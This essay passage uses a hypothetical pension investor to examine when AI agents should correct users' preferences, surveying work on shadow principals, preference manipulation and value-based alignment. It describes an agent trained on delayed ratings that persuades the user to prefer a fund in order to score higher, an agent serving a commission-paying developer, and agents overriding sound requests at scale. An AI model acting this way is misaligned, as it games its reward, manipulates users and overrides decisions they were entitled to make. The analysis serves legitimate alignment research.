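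The third risk, which can arise without malice, is that an agent may also serve developers, platforms or advertisers, whom Stocker and Lehr (2025) call "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. If Maya's fund paid her agent's developer a commission, a warning about the shares could be both sound advice and a sales technique, and she would have trouble telling the two apart. Sunstein wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he repeats both the proposal and the warning, and argues that engines can respect autonomy and dignity because people remain free to choose otherwise.

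Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to that paper, objects that somebody has to define the informed and unbiased chooser whom the engine imitates. In practice, the engine defines that chooser whenever it classifies a wish as a bias. Economists face the same problem with latent preferences, but they usually publish their models, so other economists can criticize them. Maya sees only a recommendation. She may also come to accept the engine's account of what she really wants, and her later choices will then seem to confirm it.

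### When the agent changes what the user wants

The cafeteria director has one counter for everybody, and any customer can see where the cake is. An AI agent can arrange the options differently for each user and each conversation. It can therefore correct only the people who need it, but its influence is hard to detect because users can't see the wording it chose not to use. Even a cruder system can influence people this way. Facebook once altered the emotional content of the feeds of 689,003 users and measured small shifts in the emotions they expressed in their own posts.

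Continuous influence also undermines the evidence that corrections rely on. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. Suppose Maya's agent keeps her in the fund and spends the next year sending her encouraging news about it. With made-up scores for her satisfaction:

| Outcome | By Maya's present preferences | By the preferences she would have after a year of persuasion |
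|---|---|---|
| Buy the shares | 7 | 3 |
| Keep the fund | 5 | 9 |

An agent that follows Maya's present preferences buys the shares. But an agent that developers have trained to earn high ratings a year later gets a higher rating, a 9, by keeping the fund and persuading her to prefer it. It can do this without lying, and she will sincerely say that she is pleased.

Micah Carroll and co-authors analysed this problem in 2024 by treating the user's preferences as something an agent's actions can change. Kanwal and Tran (2026) explain in *Constructive Alignment* that this analysis implies common ways of training AI each favour the preferences a person has at a particular time. Learning from demonstrations favours early preferences, learning from human ratings favours later ones, and recommender systems favour whatever engages people now.

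Carroll and co-authors also consider a cautious rule that lets an agent act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the user might have. Buying the shares fails this test, because 3 is less than 9. Doing nothing always passes, so an agent following the rule would often do nothing. P* leaves options unranked for a similar reason, but an agent can itself create the conflicting preference.

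Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence what people want and try to limit how it does so. They propose five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The agent should not set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should approve of the course of events when looking back.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal contact with the agent.
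- **Epistemic integrity.** The agent should not increase the person's factual errors.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the agent is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement offers little protection on its own, since Maya would endorse the fund after a year of persuasion. Bounded influence is meant to prevent this, but it can also block a useful correction. If Maya learns that she has the wrong company in mind, her wish for its shares should vanish at once, which is a large and sudden change. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary, so one could use an honest human adviser as the baseline, but someone would then have to decide what that adviser would have said.

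The fourth constraint is the easiest to defend. For every belief b that affects the person's preferences, it requires that

expected error in b after the interaction ≤ error in b before it.

The constraint covers only facts, so the agent needs no opinion about how much risk Maya should take. It would forbid the agent to tell her that the fund can't lose money, even if the lie led her to the better investment. But it would also let the agent stay silent and buy shares in the wrong company, since silence adds no error. Kanwal and Tran say that a system "may" also reduce errors where the evidence is reliable, which seems too weak when someone's pension is at stake. An agent could also obey the constraint and still steer Maya's choice. If it mentions every company that has collapsed and none that has prospered, each statement may make one of her beliefs more accurate while the selection leads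 her to overestimate the risk. To prevent this, the agent would have to apply the constraint to her overall estimate of the risk as well as to individual facts.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences and errors, and how much change to allow. They have not tested the constraints on a working system.

### When to correct and when to leave alone

The case for correction is strongest when the error is large, concerns a fact, and is easy to prove. If Maya has confused two companies, the agent can show her both names, and she will probably thank it. Checking takes a minute and could save most of her pension. Most people seem to approve of such help, judging by Bartling and colleagues' experiments. An agent can also catch errors that no human adviser would have time to look for.

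Scale makes the agent's errors more serious. Suppose one investment request in 50 rests on a mistake, and an agent judges 95 percent of both the mistaken and the sound requests correctly. Out of a million requests, it would flag 19,000 of the 20,000 mistaken ones, but also 49,000 of the 980,000 sound ones. About 72 percent of the people it flagged would have made no mistake. If the agent only asks them to confirm, they lose a minute each. If it overrides them, 49,000 people lose an investment they had good reason to want. The errors may also be correlated across users. A human adviser with an odd theory about shares misleads a few dozen clients, but a popular model that applied the same theory could move millions of pensions at once.

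Cosmos Institute adds that people who let an engine choose for them will lose the ability to choose for themselves, and that the right to opt out will then be of little use to them. It cites a 2025 study by Bastani and co-authors in which high-school students who practised with ChatGPT did 48 percent better on the practice problems but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without it. This is evidence that help can interfere with learning, but students practise in order to learn, whereas few people want to become good at choosing pensions. Someone who delegates that decision may have more time for decisions they care about. Losing the ability to choose is a more serious concern with an agent that helps with everything, because its users also need judgment to notice when it has begun to serve someone else.

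Some of Maya's possible reasons involve no error. She may have another pension, enjoy the risk, or want to support the company where she worked for 30 years. The last would probably count as a bias in a standard financial model. The agent can tell her how much her loyalty might cost her, but it has no fact that would prove her wrong.

### Norms and values in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, argues that AI systems should stop taking preferences as their target and instead follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Maya's agent would then act somewhat like a good financial adviser, who has to give honest warnings and avoid conflicts of interest but doesn't have to work out a client's complete ranking of investments.

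*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to companies, markets and governments. It argues that a preference ranking mixes what people value with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and omits the reasons for the ranking. It treats laundered preferences and Bernheim and Rangel's ancillary conditions as attempted repairs that expose the problem, because an analyst can't apply them without judging what is good for people, much as Kolmar argues. This is broadly right, although the judgment needed to correct for someone confusing two companies is hardly controversial.

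They propose "thick models of value", which represent people's values and norms along with the reasons for them and the connections between them. One method they describe uses a language model to interview people about a difficult decision and records what each person pays attention to when choosing. It keeps the considerations that people regard as part of living well and leaves out those that are only means to something else. If asked about her shares, Maya might mention her husband's security and her loyalty to old colleagues. The agent could then suggest putting a small part of her savings into the company, which might serve both. It could not have found this compromise if it knew only that she ranks the shares above the fund.

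The proposal is at an early stage. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe such models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Kanwal and Tran object that *Full-Stack Alignment* describes what coherent values would look like but does not provide a way to train or control a system that follows them.

Richer models don't remove the need to correct people's preferences, either. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes, passing fads and addictions, and somebody has to decide which is which. In one of their examples, a user asks about health and the assistant establishes that the user means "vitality and joy", not the longest possible life. This is a clarification if the user says so when asked, but a purified preference if the assistant infers it. A longer list of Maya's values also doesn't determine how much security she should give up for loyalty. She may never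 have decided that herself, and the agent's suggestion of 10 percent could become her answer.

Standards for a role avoid some of this, because they can require the agent to warn Maya and then obey her without working out what she really wants. But people would have to agree on the standards, and they disagree about the same things that divide economists. Some would want an adviser to refuse to put a whole pension into one company, while others would think that choice is none of the adviser's business.
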